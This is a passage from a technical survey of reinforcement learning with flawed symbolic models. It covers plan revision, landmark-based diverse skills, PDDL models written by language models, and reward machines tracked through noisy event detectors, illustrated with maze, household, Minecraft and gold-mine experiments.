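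The method also assumes that only the robot changes the world. In another experiment in the thesis, two robots shared the maze, each with its own plan for collecting every flag. Once one robot took flag C, the other could not reach any later step of its plan that included that flag. Typically one robot gave up and went to the goal while the other collected all the flags. These robots did not revise their plans, but revision could easily have made things worse, because a robot that searched room C after the other had emptied it would have deleted the fact that flag C is there, which is true at the start of every episode.

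Failure counts are even less reliable if the model limits the robot's actions. Syed also used the facts to filter actions, and when the facts were wrong, the filter blocked about 82% of the robot's opportunities to pick up the key or open the door. A failure counter in this set-up would mostly measure the filter's effect.

### Errors that leave no failures

Suppose the plan omits flag B. The program's list then has no entry for flag B, so the program has no failures to count for it. The robot may collect the other five flags in every episode without a recorded failure. It earns 500 when it could earn 600, but nothing in its model implies that 600 is possible.

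The 2016 paper leaves omissions to future work, but *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2013) had already described a remedy. If the robot picks up a flag that isn't in the plan, the program adds it and plans again. This needs no search, because picking up a flag once proves that it exists. But the plan doesn't guide the robot to the missing flag, so the robot has to find it by chance.

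The thesis recorded when these corrections happened, both in the maze and in the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. In the game, the learner had to put up buildings in the right order to produce a powerful warship. Some of its plans called for soldiers and medics that the task didn't include, and others left out necessary buildings.

| Task and error | First revision (episode) | Model correct by (episode) | Length of run (episodes) |
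|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, false flags | about 50 | 400 | 50,000 |
| Maze, omitted flags | 100 | 600 | 50,000 |
| *StarCraft*, false units | about 50 | 350 | 500 |
| *StarCraft*, omitted buildings | 30 | 200 | 500 |

In *StarCraft*, the learner took up to 70% of the run to remove the false units from its plan. A run of 500 games lasted 14 to 16 hours, so the plan could stay partly false for roughly ten hours. In the maze, the robot sometimes never found all the omitted flags. The thesis reports 450 such cases "in a total of 50000 experiments". This figure is hard to interpret because each setting was run thirty times and 50,000 is the number of episodes in a run.

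A plan with its steps in a poor order also goes undetected, because the robot can complete every step and every confidence value stays high. The plan revision tests did not cover the imagined door that did so much damage to SARSA in the earlier experiments. The thesis suggests that the same technique could check doors, but a check starts only when the robot reaches the place in question, and a false door may keep it from getting there.

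### From a single plan to a map of probabilities

Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, dropped both the search and the single plan. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a task by its states, the probabilities of moving between them and the rewards. Their abstract MDP has states such as "in room A with flag A". Solving it gives each abstract state $z$ a value, which serves as its potential:

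$$V(z) = \max_{z'} P_{zz'}\big[R_{zz'} + \gamma V(z')\big]$$

Every transition that the designer lists starts with probability 1. After each episode the program updates all of them:

$$P_{zz'} \leftarrow \begin{cases} P_{zz'} + \alpha(1 - P_{zz'}) & \text{if the robot made the transition} \\ P_{zz'} + \alpha(0 - P_{zz'}) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

If the robot makes a transition that the model lacks, the program adds it to the model with its probability set to 1, then solves the model again. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of a transition that never happens falls below 0.1 after 22 episodes. In the thesis's example, the potential of the state in which the robot is in room A with flag A and a non-existent flag G drops from 111 to 20 over 1,000 episodes.

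The update lowers a transition's probability whenever the robot doesn't make that transition, even if it never had the chance. A real door that the robot uses in one episode out of ten would end up with a probability of about 0.1 on average. The probability therefore depends on how often the robot uses the door as well as on whether the door exists. The thesis acknowledges that this could remove true beliefs, but reports that it didn't happen in the experiments, where the final models were close to the correct ones.

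Efthymiadis and Kudenko tested the method in thirty runs of 50,000 episodes. Two to six false flags did no harm, even without revision. The thesis shows why with a maze that contains flags A and D, and a model that adds flag G. A plan that puts flag G straight after flag A gives no guidance once the robot has flag A. The abstract MDP also has potentials for states without flag G, and they rise all along the real route:

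- hall A, 30
- room A, 34
- room A with flag A, 38
- hall A with flag A, 43
- room D with flag A, 46
- room D with flags A and D, 55

Omitting one to three flags did hurt the learner, and revision brought it to about the level of a learner with a revised plan. Revision also worked when Efthymiadis and Kudenko combined false and omitted flags with wrong doors and misplaced flags, although some of these randomly generated models may have contained no correct facts.

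These results seem to conflict with Grześ and Kudenko's finding that giving every abstract state a potential made SARSA explore too widely. Tuning may explain some of the difference, since the thesis found that a discount factor of 0.9 in the abstract model worked much better than 0.8 or 0.99.

Because the model contains probabilities, it can also describe a world with random outcomes. Efthymiadis and Kudenko simulated a small drone that had to find a person in a building without being caught. Rooms off the safe route had a 0.4 to 0.6 probability of detection, and corridors 0.7 to 0.9. With two to five random errors in the model, the learner that revised it quickly matched the one given a correct model. Without revision, the learner needed about 1,000 episodes in most of the four buildings, and in one it took more than 4,000 to start improving. All the learners performed equally well after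 15,000 episodes, so here the errors only slowed learning.

Some abstract models grew to more than 100,000 states and took over five minutes to solve, with the slowest taking 17 minutes. At five minutes each, solving such a model after every one of 50,000 episodes would take about 174 days, so the method is practical at that size only if the model is solved much faster or less often later on.

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same uncertainty in a video game whose world is too large to search. Its program starts with lists from a language model of the items needed to make other items. Some of the listed items don't exist in the game. For each item, the program counts the successes and failures of three actions: mining, crafting and smelting. It treats the list of required items as wrong only when all three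 actions have failed repeatedly. It then replaces the list using the requirements of similar items that it has already obtained.

If an item still can't be obtained after a set number of such revisions, the program flags it as possibly non-existent and stops treating it as a requirement for anything else. It keeps the item, which may be real but hard to obtain, and resets the item's requirements to a stock of every resource the program has used in crafting so far.

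## A household robot given subgoals from an incomplete model

A program that counts failures can find a mistake in a plan only if the mistake makes a step fail. But a robot can complete a step exactly as written and then be unable to finish the task. Guan and colleagues studied this problem in a simulated house and designed a learner that can succeed without correcting the model.

The robot has to reach a spot in a locked room. To get there, it must pick up the red key, recharge at a dock, open the door and go in. As described earlier, the user's model leaves out the battery and wrongly assumes that the door stays open. She also writes that any of the several keys opens the door, when only the red one does.

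### Meeting a subgoal in a useless way

Suppose the learner trains one small policy, called a skill, for each step of the plan, as in Illanes and colleagues' method. Each skill receives a reward when the facts its step should produce become true.

The first step is to pick up a key. The robot earns the reward fastest by taking the nearest key, which is the wrong one. The skill still meets its goal, since "has-key" becomes true every time. The skill for opening the door then always starts with a key that doesn't fit, so more practice doesn't help. A record of failures would show them at the door, one step after the actual mistake.

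Suppose the robot happens to take the red key. The skill for opening the door learns the shortest way to the door, which doesn't pass the charging dock. The door opens and "door-open" becomes true, but the robot has no charge left to go through.

In both cases the subgoal is too easy to satisfy. "Has-key" is true whichever key the robot holds, and "door-open" is true whether or not the battery is flat. The reward doesn't favour the way of satisfying them that leads to the destination, so the learner settles on the quicker one.

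The mistake about the door has the opposite effect, making the subgoal too strict. The robot may enter the room many times, as the task requires, but the skill never receives its reward because the door has closed.

### How wrong the model can be

Guan and colleagues define a minimum that a model has to get right, which they call a "minimally viable task representation". It depends on the order in which facts become true. In a plan, fact $f_i$ precedes fact $f_j$, written $f_i \prec f_j$, if $f_i$ is true at some point before $f_j$ first becomes true. The model has to meet two conditions:

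1. The model's goal facts are all true together only in states that really achieve the goal.
2. At least one successful route through the real environment makes the facts true in the order given by some plan of the model.

Let $\mathcal{F}(s,f)=1$ mean that fact $f$ holds in the real state $s$. The second condition then requires a plan and a successful route $s_0, \dots, s_g$ such that, for every pair $f_i \prec f_j$ in the plan, the route contains states $s_m$ and $s_n$ with $m<n$ and

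$$\mathcal{F}(s_m,f_i)=1,\qquad \mathcal{F}(s_n,f_j)=1,\qquad \mathcal{F}(s_l,f_j)=0\ \text{ for all } l<n$$

The model needs only one plan that matches a route the robot can take. Its other plans can all be wrong, and the robot need not be able to carry out any action as written. But the detectors that report the facts must be correct.

The model meets the condition despite its mistake about keys, because one of its plans uses the red key and a real route matches that plan. It also meets the condition despite leaving out the battery, because its plans don't include charge and so don't restrict when the robot recharges. It is less clear whether the model meets the condition when the door closes itself. In every plan the door is ajar before the robot reaches the destination, so a matching route must include a state that the detector counts as "ajar". If no such state exists, the model fails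 the condition, although the learner may still succeed because it never uses the fact that the door is ajar.

A user can't check the second condition by rereading her model. She would have to know a route that works.

### Keeping only what every plan shares

The learner can't tell which of the model's plans is the good one, so it relies on landmarks, the facts that become true in every valid plan. The first household model in Guan and colleagues' experiments, which does include charging, has these actions:

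| Action | Preconditions | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a key (yellow, green or red) | none | has-key, holding that key |
| Charge | has-key | charged |
| Open the door | has-key | door-open |
| Pass through the door | door-open, charged | at-final-room, door-ajar |
| Go to the destination | at-final-room | at-destination |

Software can find the landmarks by working backwards from the goal. Only one action adds "at-destination", and it requires "at-final-room". Only passing through the door adds "at-final-room", and that requires "door-open" and "charged", both of which require "has-key". If several actions could add a fact, only the preconditions they share would be landmarks. The robot must therefore get a key, then charge and open the door in either order, then enter the final room and go to the destination.

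This procedure removes two false statements from the subgoals. The model has plans for all three keys, so no particular key is a landmark, and the subgoals don't include the claim that the yellow one works. "Door-ajar" is true in every plan, but Guan and colleagues keep only the goal and facts that some action requires, so it is dropped because no action requires it. Landmarks also leave out actions, so the robot doesn't have to make a fact true in the way the user had in mind.

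The order of the landmarks is reliable because it holds in every plan, including the one that matches a real route. Guan and colleagues also claim that it holds for every successful route, which their argument doesn't support. If the house had an open window that the user forgot, the robot could reach the destination without a key. The order would still hold for the route through the door, and the method needs only one such route. But a learner that follows the landmarks might never find the window.

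### Rewarding skills for ending in different states

The landmark "has-key" still doesn't distinguish the red key from the others. The learner therefore trains several skills for each landmark and rewards them for ending in different states. When skill $z$ ends in a state $s$ where the landmark is true, its reward is

$$R(s) = 1 + \alpha \log p(z \mid s)$$

and if it doesn't reach the landmark, it gets nothing. If the learner tries all skills equally often, $p(z \mid s)$ is the share of visits to end state $s$ that skill $z$ has made. A skill that has an end state to itself gets the full reward, because $\log 1 = 0$. One that shares its end state gets less, but the learner caps the penalty below 1, so reaching the landmark always beats missing it.

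Suppose there are two skills, A and B, for the landmark "door-open", and $\alpha = 0.5$. At first both go straight to the door and end with a flat battery. Each accounts for half the visits to that state, so each earns $1 + 0.5 \log 0.5$, or about 0.65. Then B crosses the charging dock while exploring. It ends with the door open and the battery charged, a state A has never reached, and earns 1. As B repeats this, A's share of visits to the flat-battery state rises. At 80%, A earns about 0.89, so it would gain little by following B to the dock.

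Guan and colleagues prove that skills gain by separating, but they assume the reward for reaching the landmark is worth the same on both routes. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra move lowers the reward's value by 1%. In this example, B gains from visiting the dock only if the detour adds at most 42 moves.

A higher-level controller uses Q-learning to learn which sequence of skills to use. The robot is stranded after A but can reach the destination after B, so the controller learns to choose B. The learner needs no symbol for the battery, but the raw state has to include the charge level, or the two end states would look the same. The designer doesn't need to know how many skills are necessary, because the learner can keep adding them until it finds no new end state or reaches a set maximum.

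The weakness of this approach is that it treats every difference between raw states as meaningful. If the robot could also switch ten lamps on or off, every end state would have 1,024 versions, nearly all of them irrelevant to the task. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that learning diverse skills can become impractical when the state space is very large.

### Results in three small worlds

The experiments divide the user's mistakes between two household models. The model in the table includes charging but is wrong about the keys and the door. The other contains only the last two actions, with no preconditions for passing through the door. Its first landmark is being in the final room, so the robot has to learn about the key, the lock and the battery on its own.

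In a world based on *Minecraft*, the robot must make a ladder from a plank and a stick, which takes several pieces of wood. The model requires only that some wood has been processed, and using the wood doesn't delete that fact, so one piece appears to be enough for the whole ladder. A robot that brings a single piece to the workshop has met the subgoal but can't finish the ladder.

The last world is a version of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* starring Mario. He has to fetch two keys from the floor below and come back up to open a door. The ladder breaks after one use, and a tube leads down but not up, so he must go down by the tube and return by the ladder. The model includes only one key, leaves out the tube and has him climb down the ladder. If he does, he meets the subgoal "at-bottom" but can't get back up.

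Guan and colleagues compared their learner with four others:

- one that trained a skill for each action in the plan
- one that used the same landmarks and controller, but with a single skill per landmark and no reward for diversity
- one that used the number of landmarks reached as a potential, a form of plan-based shaping
- plain Q-learning with a reward only at the goal

They trained each learner with ten random seeds and ran each final policy ten times. Their learner solved all the tasks with high success rates, and all four alternatives failed. In a version of the Mario world where the learner saw only images, its average success rate was 0.9, which they call comparable to the result without images.

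The second alternative is the most informative, because it differs from the full method only in lacking diverse skills. Its failure suggests that removing false subgoals from a plan isn't enough if the remaining ones are too weak. The shaping learner had a similar problem, since the wrong key raised its potential as much as the right one. When Guan and colleagues supplied complete and correct models, their learner and the first two alternatives all reached a success rate of 1.0. The mistakes in the models therefore caused the difference in performance, though Guan and colleagues built these small worlds to contain this sort of trap.

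### When no successful route fits the model

The Mario model works because "at-bottom" doesn't specify how he gets there. Suppose the expert had added the fact "has climbed down the ladder" and made it a precondition for picking up the key. That fact would then be a landmark, and every skill that achieved it would break the ladder. Mario would complete subgoals but never open the door, because he couldn't get back up. Learning diverse skills wouldn't help, since every skill that achieved the landmark would leave him stranded.

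A landmark that is impossible to reach would prevent the robot from practising anything beyond it. In Guan and colleagues' algorithm, later skills start where earlier ones end, and when a skill runs out of time, the episode ends and the robot starts again from the beginning. The algorithm doesn't drop or reorder landmarks, however often they fail. Guan and colleagues say landmarks may still help when a model doesn't meet their condition, but they can't offer any guarantee.

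### Learning what the model leaves out

Some gaps in a model are easy to detect because the planner finds no plan. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) uses this failure as the signal to start learning. In its puzzle, a ball blocks a locked door, and the model has no action for moving the ball out of the way. The robot explores until it moves the ball by chance and reaches a state from which the planner can find a plan. The program then works backwards through that plan to find which facts must be true for the plan to work, and trains a skill to make them true.

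When the skill is reliable enough, the program adds it to the model as a new action. The action's preconditions are a set of facts for which the skill's average value is above 0.9. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, this means the skill must reach its subgoal in about ten moves on average. Over ten runs, this learner earned more reward than three Q-learners in 40,000 episodes of training on three puzzles. The Q-learners needed 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to converge. The learner also used its new action in the third puzzle without further training, although the action would stop working if the door moved by even one square.

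Sarathy and colleagues assume that the actions already in the model are accurate. If the model contained a false rule that any key opens the door, the planner would always find a plan, so their program would not detect the gap in the model. After each failure, the algorithm as written would usually explore for a single move, find the same faulty plan and try it again.

*SAGE* (Chester, Dann and colleagues, 2022) lets a learned controller choose the goals for a planner whose model is too limited to plan far ahead. In a simulated taxi service, the model includes the roads and the rules for carrying passengers, but not the fact that new passengers always appear near the top left corner. A planner with the fixed goal of delivering the current passenger leaves the taxi waiting at the bottom right after each trip, while the learned controller sends it back to the top left.

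In a *Minecraft*-like world, the learner with a planner collected about 65 of 75 coins. A learner with the same pretrained skills but no planner often got stuck in the first room. These results come from three random seeds. The models were incomplete but contained no deliberately added false statements.

When the planner finds no plan, Sarathy and colleagues treat the failure as a gap in the model, while Chester and colleagues penalise the controller for choosing an impossible goal. The penalty saves time if the model is right about what is impossible. In the puzzle with the ball, though, it would teach the controller to avoid opening the door, which the robot could do. If the model instead contained a false action, the step would run out of time and the controller would choose another goal, but the planner would keep using the false action in later plans.

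A robot can also compare the result of each step with the model's prediction. *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2020) did this with a real robot that fitted a shape into a hole using plans from a simulator. When a movement had an unexpected result, a person showed the robot how to finish, and it learned a local skill for that region. The demonstrations worked better if they started with the shape back outside the hole, before the point where the prediction had failed. Similarly, if the household robot picks up the wrong key, the prediction "has-key" comes true and the failure appears at the door, but the robot has to go back and choose another key.

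### False facts in models written by language models

A learner can estimate a model itself instead of getting one from a user, as in Sreedharan and Katz's *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates*. Guan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that language models could supply one. Since then, researchers have tested language models that write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for models in the style of STRIPS. A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Most of these studies have a program carry out the plan directly instead of training a reinforcement learner, so they show which false facts appear and how they affect the plan's execution, but not how they affect training.

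In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), Gong, Zhu and colleagues had language models write both files while exploring text-based games. A planner computes a plan from the files, and the game executes it. If either step fails, the language model receives the error message and has up to five attempts to correct the files. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, the system found a hidden coin in 86 of 100 trials and completed 38 of 100 tasks in a harder household game.

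Gong and colleagues examined 27 uncorrected errors from failed household trials. About a third were slips of syntax or typing. (People make these too. The household model printed in Guan and colleagues' appendix declares the fact "charge" and then uses "charged".) Another third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as leaving out that the robot must hold an object before putting it down. The remaining errors were in the problem files:

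- **Invented facts.** One file placed a wine bottle in a cabinet although the robot had never seen a wine bottle. The planner can then produce a plan that looks valid and fails in the game.
- **Impossible or pointless goals.** Some files told the robot to find an object that it was already holding. The language model sometimes wrote the same unreachable goal again after an error message.
- **Forgotten facts.** The language model sometimes overwrote the file instead of adding to it and lost a room that the robot had already visited. Some trials ended with the robot rediscovering the same area over and over.

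A false rule can also lead to a false fact. In one coin game, the first two exits were closed doors, and the language model wrote an action for moving that always required an open door. This worked in the first room. The next passage had no door, so the planner could find a way through only if there was a door to open. The language model added a closed door to the problem file, and the robot tried to open it but got a message that there was no door. The language model then added a fact for passages without doors, and the next plan worked.

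The repair was easy partly because Gong and colleagues replaced the games' vague replies, such as "Nothing happens", with specific ones, such as "You can't slice without a knife", and reset the game after a failed plan. A reinforcement learner usually gets only a low reward when it fails, and a robot that has broken a ladder can't undo the damage. Even with these advantages, writing a model sometimes made results worse. GPT-4.1 found the coin in 94 trials when it chose actions directly, but in only 48 when it wrote files for the planner.

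Success didn't show that a model was correct. Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from successful coin games and reused them in new trials:

| Domain file | Number of files | Successful new trials |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 20 of 30 |
| Missing the robot's starting place in the action for opening doors | 5 | 20 of 50 |
| Missing the condition about closed doors in the action for moving | 2 | 8 of 20 |

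Seven of the ten files had defects that the original games had never exposed. Newer language models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the kinds of error here are more informative than how many there were.

Plans that look valid but are wrong don't appear in every study. *AlgoPilot* (2026) reports none among more than a thousand failures by the language model GLM-5 on planning problems. All of GLM-5's files that reached the planner and failed were malformed or had no solution. One possible reason for the difference is that Gong and colleagues' language models had to describe buildings they had only partly seen.

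*UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that learns planning models from recorded robot demonstrations. Among failed models, 48% had syntax errors, 39% lacked a critical action and 35% contained contradictory preconditions and effects. Automatic checks corrected all of these. But when robots used the finished models, just over half of the remaining failures came from misidentified or mislocated objects, which gave the planner a false starting state. A third came from missing actions or facts. These last two proportions are rough, since they would fit a total of only 15 failures. In *SPAR* (2025), which tested models for aerial robots, most syntax errors occurred in the more complex domains.

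Language models can also repair planning models. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) had them correct faulty domain files, then checked the results against plans that should work and plans that should fail. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.87, against 0.49 for a conventional repair program. F1 combines the share of proposed repairs that are correct with the share of necessary repairs that are found. But the files repaired by the best language model passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain. A single wrong precondition on an action can block every plan that uses that action, so an almost entirely correct file can still fail most of its tests.

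## Reward machines whose event detectors are wrong

A robot can fail even if every statement in its model is true, because it can misread the events the model mentions. For example, the office robot that mistakes tea for coffee is wrong about which stage of the task it has reached. Li and colleagues studied this problem in four simulated worlds, the simplest of which is a mine where a robot confuses gold with iron pyrite (fool's gold).

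### The gold-mining problem

The mine is a four-by-four grid with a depot in the bottom left corner. The robot has to dig up some gold and take it to the depot. All four cells in the right-hand column contain gold. Two cells in the second column contain pyrite, which is worthless.

The reward machine is correct. It moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when the robot digs up gold, and it gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the depot. Reaching the depot without gold ends the episode with no reward. The robot receives a penalty of 0.02 for every move but none for digging.

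The robot always observes its location, but not whether it has dug up gold. Li and colleagues give it a fixed estimate of the chance of gold in each cell: 0.8 for the four cells that contain gold, 0.6 and 0.3 for the two with pyrite, and 0 everywhere else.

The robot has only a detector that may be wrong, but correct labels determine its reward during training, so it can never earn a reward for fool's gold.

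### Three ways to track progress

The robot has to estimate the machine's state from its history $h_t$, which is everything it has observed and done up to time $t$. Li and colleagues compare three methods.

**Naive** tracking treats every detection as true. The detector $\mathcal{M}$ gives a yes or no for each proposition, and the robot updates its estimated state $\hat{u}$ with the machine's own transition function $\delta_u$:

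$$\hat{u}_t = \delta_u\big(\hat{u}_{t-1}, \mathcal{M}(h_t)\big)$$

If the detector outputs "gold" whenever the estimate is at least 0.5, it is wrong about only one cell in the mine, the pyrite cell whose estimate is 0.6. But if the robot digs in that cell, its estimated state moves to $u_1$ and stays there, because the machine has no transition back.

**Independent Belief Updating**, or IBU, keeps a belief $\tilde{u}$, which is a probability for each state of the machine. The detector now gives a probability for each possible set of true propositions, $\sigma$. The method adds up all the ways of arriving in state $u$:

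$$\tilde{u}_t[u] = \sum_{\sigma,\,u'} \mathbb{1}\big[\delta_u(u',\sigma)=u\big]\cdot \tilde{u}_{t-1}[u']\cdot \mathcal{M}(h_t)[\sigma]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The multiplication is correct only if each detection is independent of the earlier ones.

**Temporal Dependency Modelling**, or TDM, skips the separate propositions and predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history:

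$$\tilde{u}_t = \mathcal{M}(h_t)$$

In the larger worlds, $\mathcal{M}$ is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. It learns from recorded histories labelled with the correct machine state at each step. In the mine, TDM needs no network and works like IBU, except that it updates the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell.

### Digging twice in the same cell

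Suppose the robot digs in the cell with a 0.3 chance of gold. With IBU, its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after the first dig. A second dig adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, which makes 0.51. After $k$ digs the belief is

$$1 - 0.7^k$$

or about 0.83 after five digs and 0.97 after ten.

The cell either contains gold or doesn't, so every dig there has the same result, and digging again adds no information. Given what the robot knows, the chance that it has gold stays at 0.3 however often it digs. IBU's calculation would be right if every dig had its own 30% chance of turning up gold, but the detector's errors are correlated, so IBU counts the same guess repeatedly as new evidence.

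Five free digs in this pyrite cell produce a stronger belief than the 0.8 from one dig in a real gold cell. Digging in different cells is a better way to become more certain. With TDM, digging in two of the 0.8 cells gives a belief of $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$.

Updating only once per cell works because the robot can recognise a cell it has already dug in. A robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, and its detector may make the same mistake about many similar images. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to learn how the detector's errors on different images are related.

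### What the theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that the robot's problem is equivalent to a partially observable one, in which the learner cannot see part of the state, including the state of the reward machine. The best policy may therefore depend on the whole history.

Replacing the event detector with a different one provably doesn't change the optimal behaviour, as long as the policy can use the whole history. A detector computes its output from the history, so a policy given one detector can ignore it, work out another detector's outputs from the history, and act as it would have with that other detector. Like the invariance theorem for shaping rewards, this result doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy in a limited time.

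A third theorem concerns a robot that can see the correct labels. In a fully observable environment, the labels don't change its best behaviour, since it could work them out from what it has already seen. If part of the environment is hidden, they can matter a great deal. In the proof's example, the environment is in one of two hidden states, and a different action earns the reward in each. The robot can earn the reward at every step if it sees a label revealing the state, but otherwise it has to guess.

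Finally, Li and colleagues compare the tracking methods. They call a method consistent if, with some ideal detector, it always produces the correct belief for the history so far.

| Method | Consistent if fully observable | Consistent if partially observable |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | yes | no |
| IBU | yes | no |
| TDM | yes | yes |

Naive tracking fails in partially observable environments because it can't represent a 50% chance of being in a state. Independent Belief Updating (IBU) can represent such probabilities, but it fails because it can't correct them when later evidence shows they were wrong. Suppose a car crosses a junction without seeing the light, and IBU assigns a probability of 0.5 to the machine's "ran a red light" state. The car then sees proof that the light was green. If no transition leads out of that state, its probability can never fall below 0.5, whatever the detector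 reports next.

Consistency requires an ideal detector, so it does not protect against a poor one. All three methods are consistent in the mine, where the robot sees its position, but Naive and IBU still go wrong there.

### Fool's gold, red lights and a dirty kitchen

The other three worlds are harder, and in each the learner is a neural network:

- **Traffic Light.** A car has to drive through a junction, pick up a package and return home. Its camera only faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. The penalty for running a red light comes later, when the car gets home.
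- **Kitchen.** A robot starts in the foyer of a house and has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore needs doing with a probability of 2/3, but the robot can't see which ones until it enters the kitchen. It earns 1 for leaving once the kitchen is clean, and pays 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and 0.05 for each chore.
- **Colour Matching.** A robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour is named in an instruction, then enter a portal.

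For each of these worlds, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the detectors on the policy's experience so that the errors couldn't be due to a lack of data. They compared the three methods with an "oracle" learner that had the correct labels and a learner that had a memory but no reward machine. The learning curves average eight runs and cover about 1 million steps in the mine, 20 million in Traffic Light, 10 million in Kitchen and 40 million in Colour Matching.

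TDM learned about as fast as the oracle in all four worlds and reached a similar return. The learner without a reward machine made little progress in any of them, so even an unreliable reading of the machine can be better than none. Naive and IBU did well in some worlds and badly in others:

| World | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs in a nearby pyrite cell and goes straight to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells, then goes to the depot | digs in several different cells, then goes to the depot |
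| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even when the light is red | faces the junction and waits for green | same as IBU |
| Kitchen | enters and does the remaining chores | wanders about outside the kitchen and leaves the chores undone | enters and does the remaining chores |

IBU makes the same mistake in the kitchen example as it does when the agent digs twice. At every step outside the kitchen, the detector gives each chore a 1/3 chance of being done already. After $t$ steps, IBU's belief that a given chore is done is $1 - (2/3)^t$, or about 0.98 after ten steps. Multiplying the beliefs for the three chores gives a belief of about 0.95 that the whole kitchen is clean. The correct probability is 1/27, or about 0.04, however long the agent walks around the foyer.

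Naive tracking also makes an error in the kitchen, but a harmless one. It rounds the 1/3 chance that a chore is already done down to zero, so the robot assumes that every chore still needs doing, goes in and sees which ones do. In Traffic Light the same rounding causes the bad behaviour. The light is usually not red, so the robot assumes that it has committed no violation whenever it reverses through. An error that makes the task look finished is worse than one that makes it look unfinished, because it leaves the robot with no reason to check.

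All three methods learned effective policies in Colour Matching, although only TDM tracked the reward machine accurately when Li and colleagues tested the methods on random behaviour. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the trained robots could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer.

### Why the true reward did not correct the robots

Training didn't remove the bad behaviour, even though none of these robots ever earned anything for a false event. Li and colleagues attribute this to what each robot believes. With Naive tracking, the robot that has dug up pyrite is certain that it has gold, so it heads for the depot. With IBU, digging again seems to that robot to improve its chances of having gold, and the robot in the foyer has no reason to enter a kitchen that it believes is almost certainly clean.

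This doesn't fully explain why all the unrewarded trips had so little effect. One likely reason is that a wrong estimate makes two different situations look alike. A robot that returns from the right-hand column with real gold crosses the second column in estimated state $u_1$, and those trips end in a reward, so Q-learning gives a high value to being there in $u_1$. When the robot digs up pyrite, it is in the same column with the same estimated state. The value earned with real gold then makes the pyrite dig look worthwhile. Trips with pyrite lower that value, but trips with gold raise it again. (The robot also has a record of the cells it has dug in, which could help it tell the trips apart, but its value estimates are simple sums that may not make full use of this record.)

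Traffic Light is also difficult because the penalty for running the red light is delayed until the car gets home. With correct labels, the machine changes state as the car runs the light, so the learner can connect the drop in expected return with that moment. The estimated state under Naive tracking doesn't change when the car reverses through the light, so the learner receives the penalty at home with no visible cause. The penalty then lowers the value the learner assigns to coming home, even after a legal crossing.

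In the kitchen, the robot's belief is about the same after a long wait as after cleaning, so the policy can't use it to distinguish the two. Entering the kitchen brings an immediate penalty of 0.05, and the reward comes only after the whole sequence of chores. A robot that does everything right gets about 0.85 on average before discounting, since two of the three chores usually need doing, but it has to discover that sequence first.

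### How much noise does harm

The damage from a bad detector can appear suddenly as its errors grow. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, an earlier version of the same work, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) gradually increased the detector's errors in the mine from none to a chosen pattern. Naive tracking worked well while every error was small, but failed as soon as the detector's estimate for any cell fell on the wrong side of 50%. IBU did poorly overall, and its agent usually exploited the errors by digging repeatedly in the same cell.

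Detection errors can also first appear after training. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained ten learners in each of two small worlds, using perfect labels and correct reward machines. They then tested each learner for 1,000 episodes while randomly removing or replacing one detected event at a given share of steps. Without this noise, every learner had a 100% success rate.

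| Steps with a false label | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

In CookieWorld, the robot presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find it. At 30% noise, successful episodes took about 41 steps on average, compared with 36 without noise. Failed episodes ran to the 500-step limit, so the robot was stuck more often than it was slowed down.

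In SymbolWorld, a sign at the start shows which symbol the robot should fetch and sometimes from which room. Every failure there came from fetching the wrong symbol. If noise alters the first reading of the sign, the machine moves to the state for a different task, and the robot pursues that task even if every later label is correct. Such failures are rare because the noise has to affect that one reading. Nodari and Cerutti conclude that robustness depends on the structure of the machine and the environment, so the detector's error rate alone doesn't predict how often the robot will fail.

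Much smaller error rates do serious harm in a longer task. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RM-VLM* on a grid with six coloured shapes, where the robot had to visit all the red ones, then the blue, then the green. They flipped each label at random, both in the robot's training recordings and in the tests. Their tracking method, Belief, extends IBU with knowledge of which conditions must hold before others can (for example, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open) and which propositions can be true together.

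| Labels flipped | Episodes in which Naive lost track | Success with Naive | Success with IBU | Success with Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

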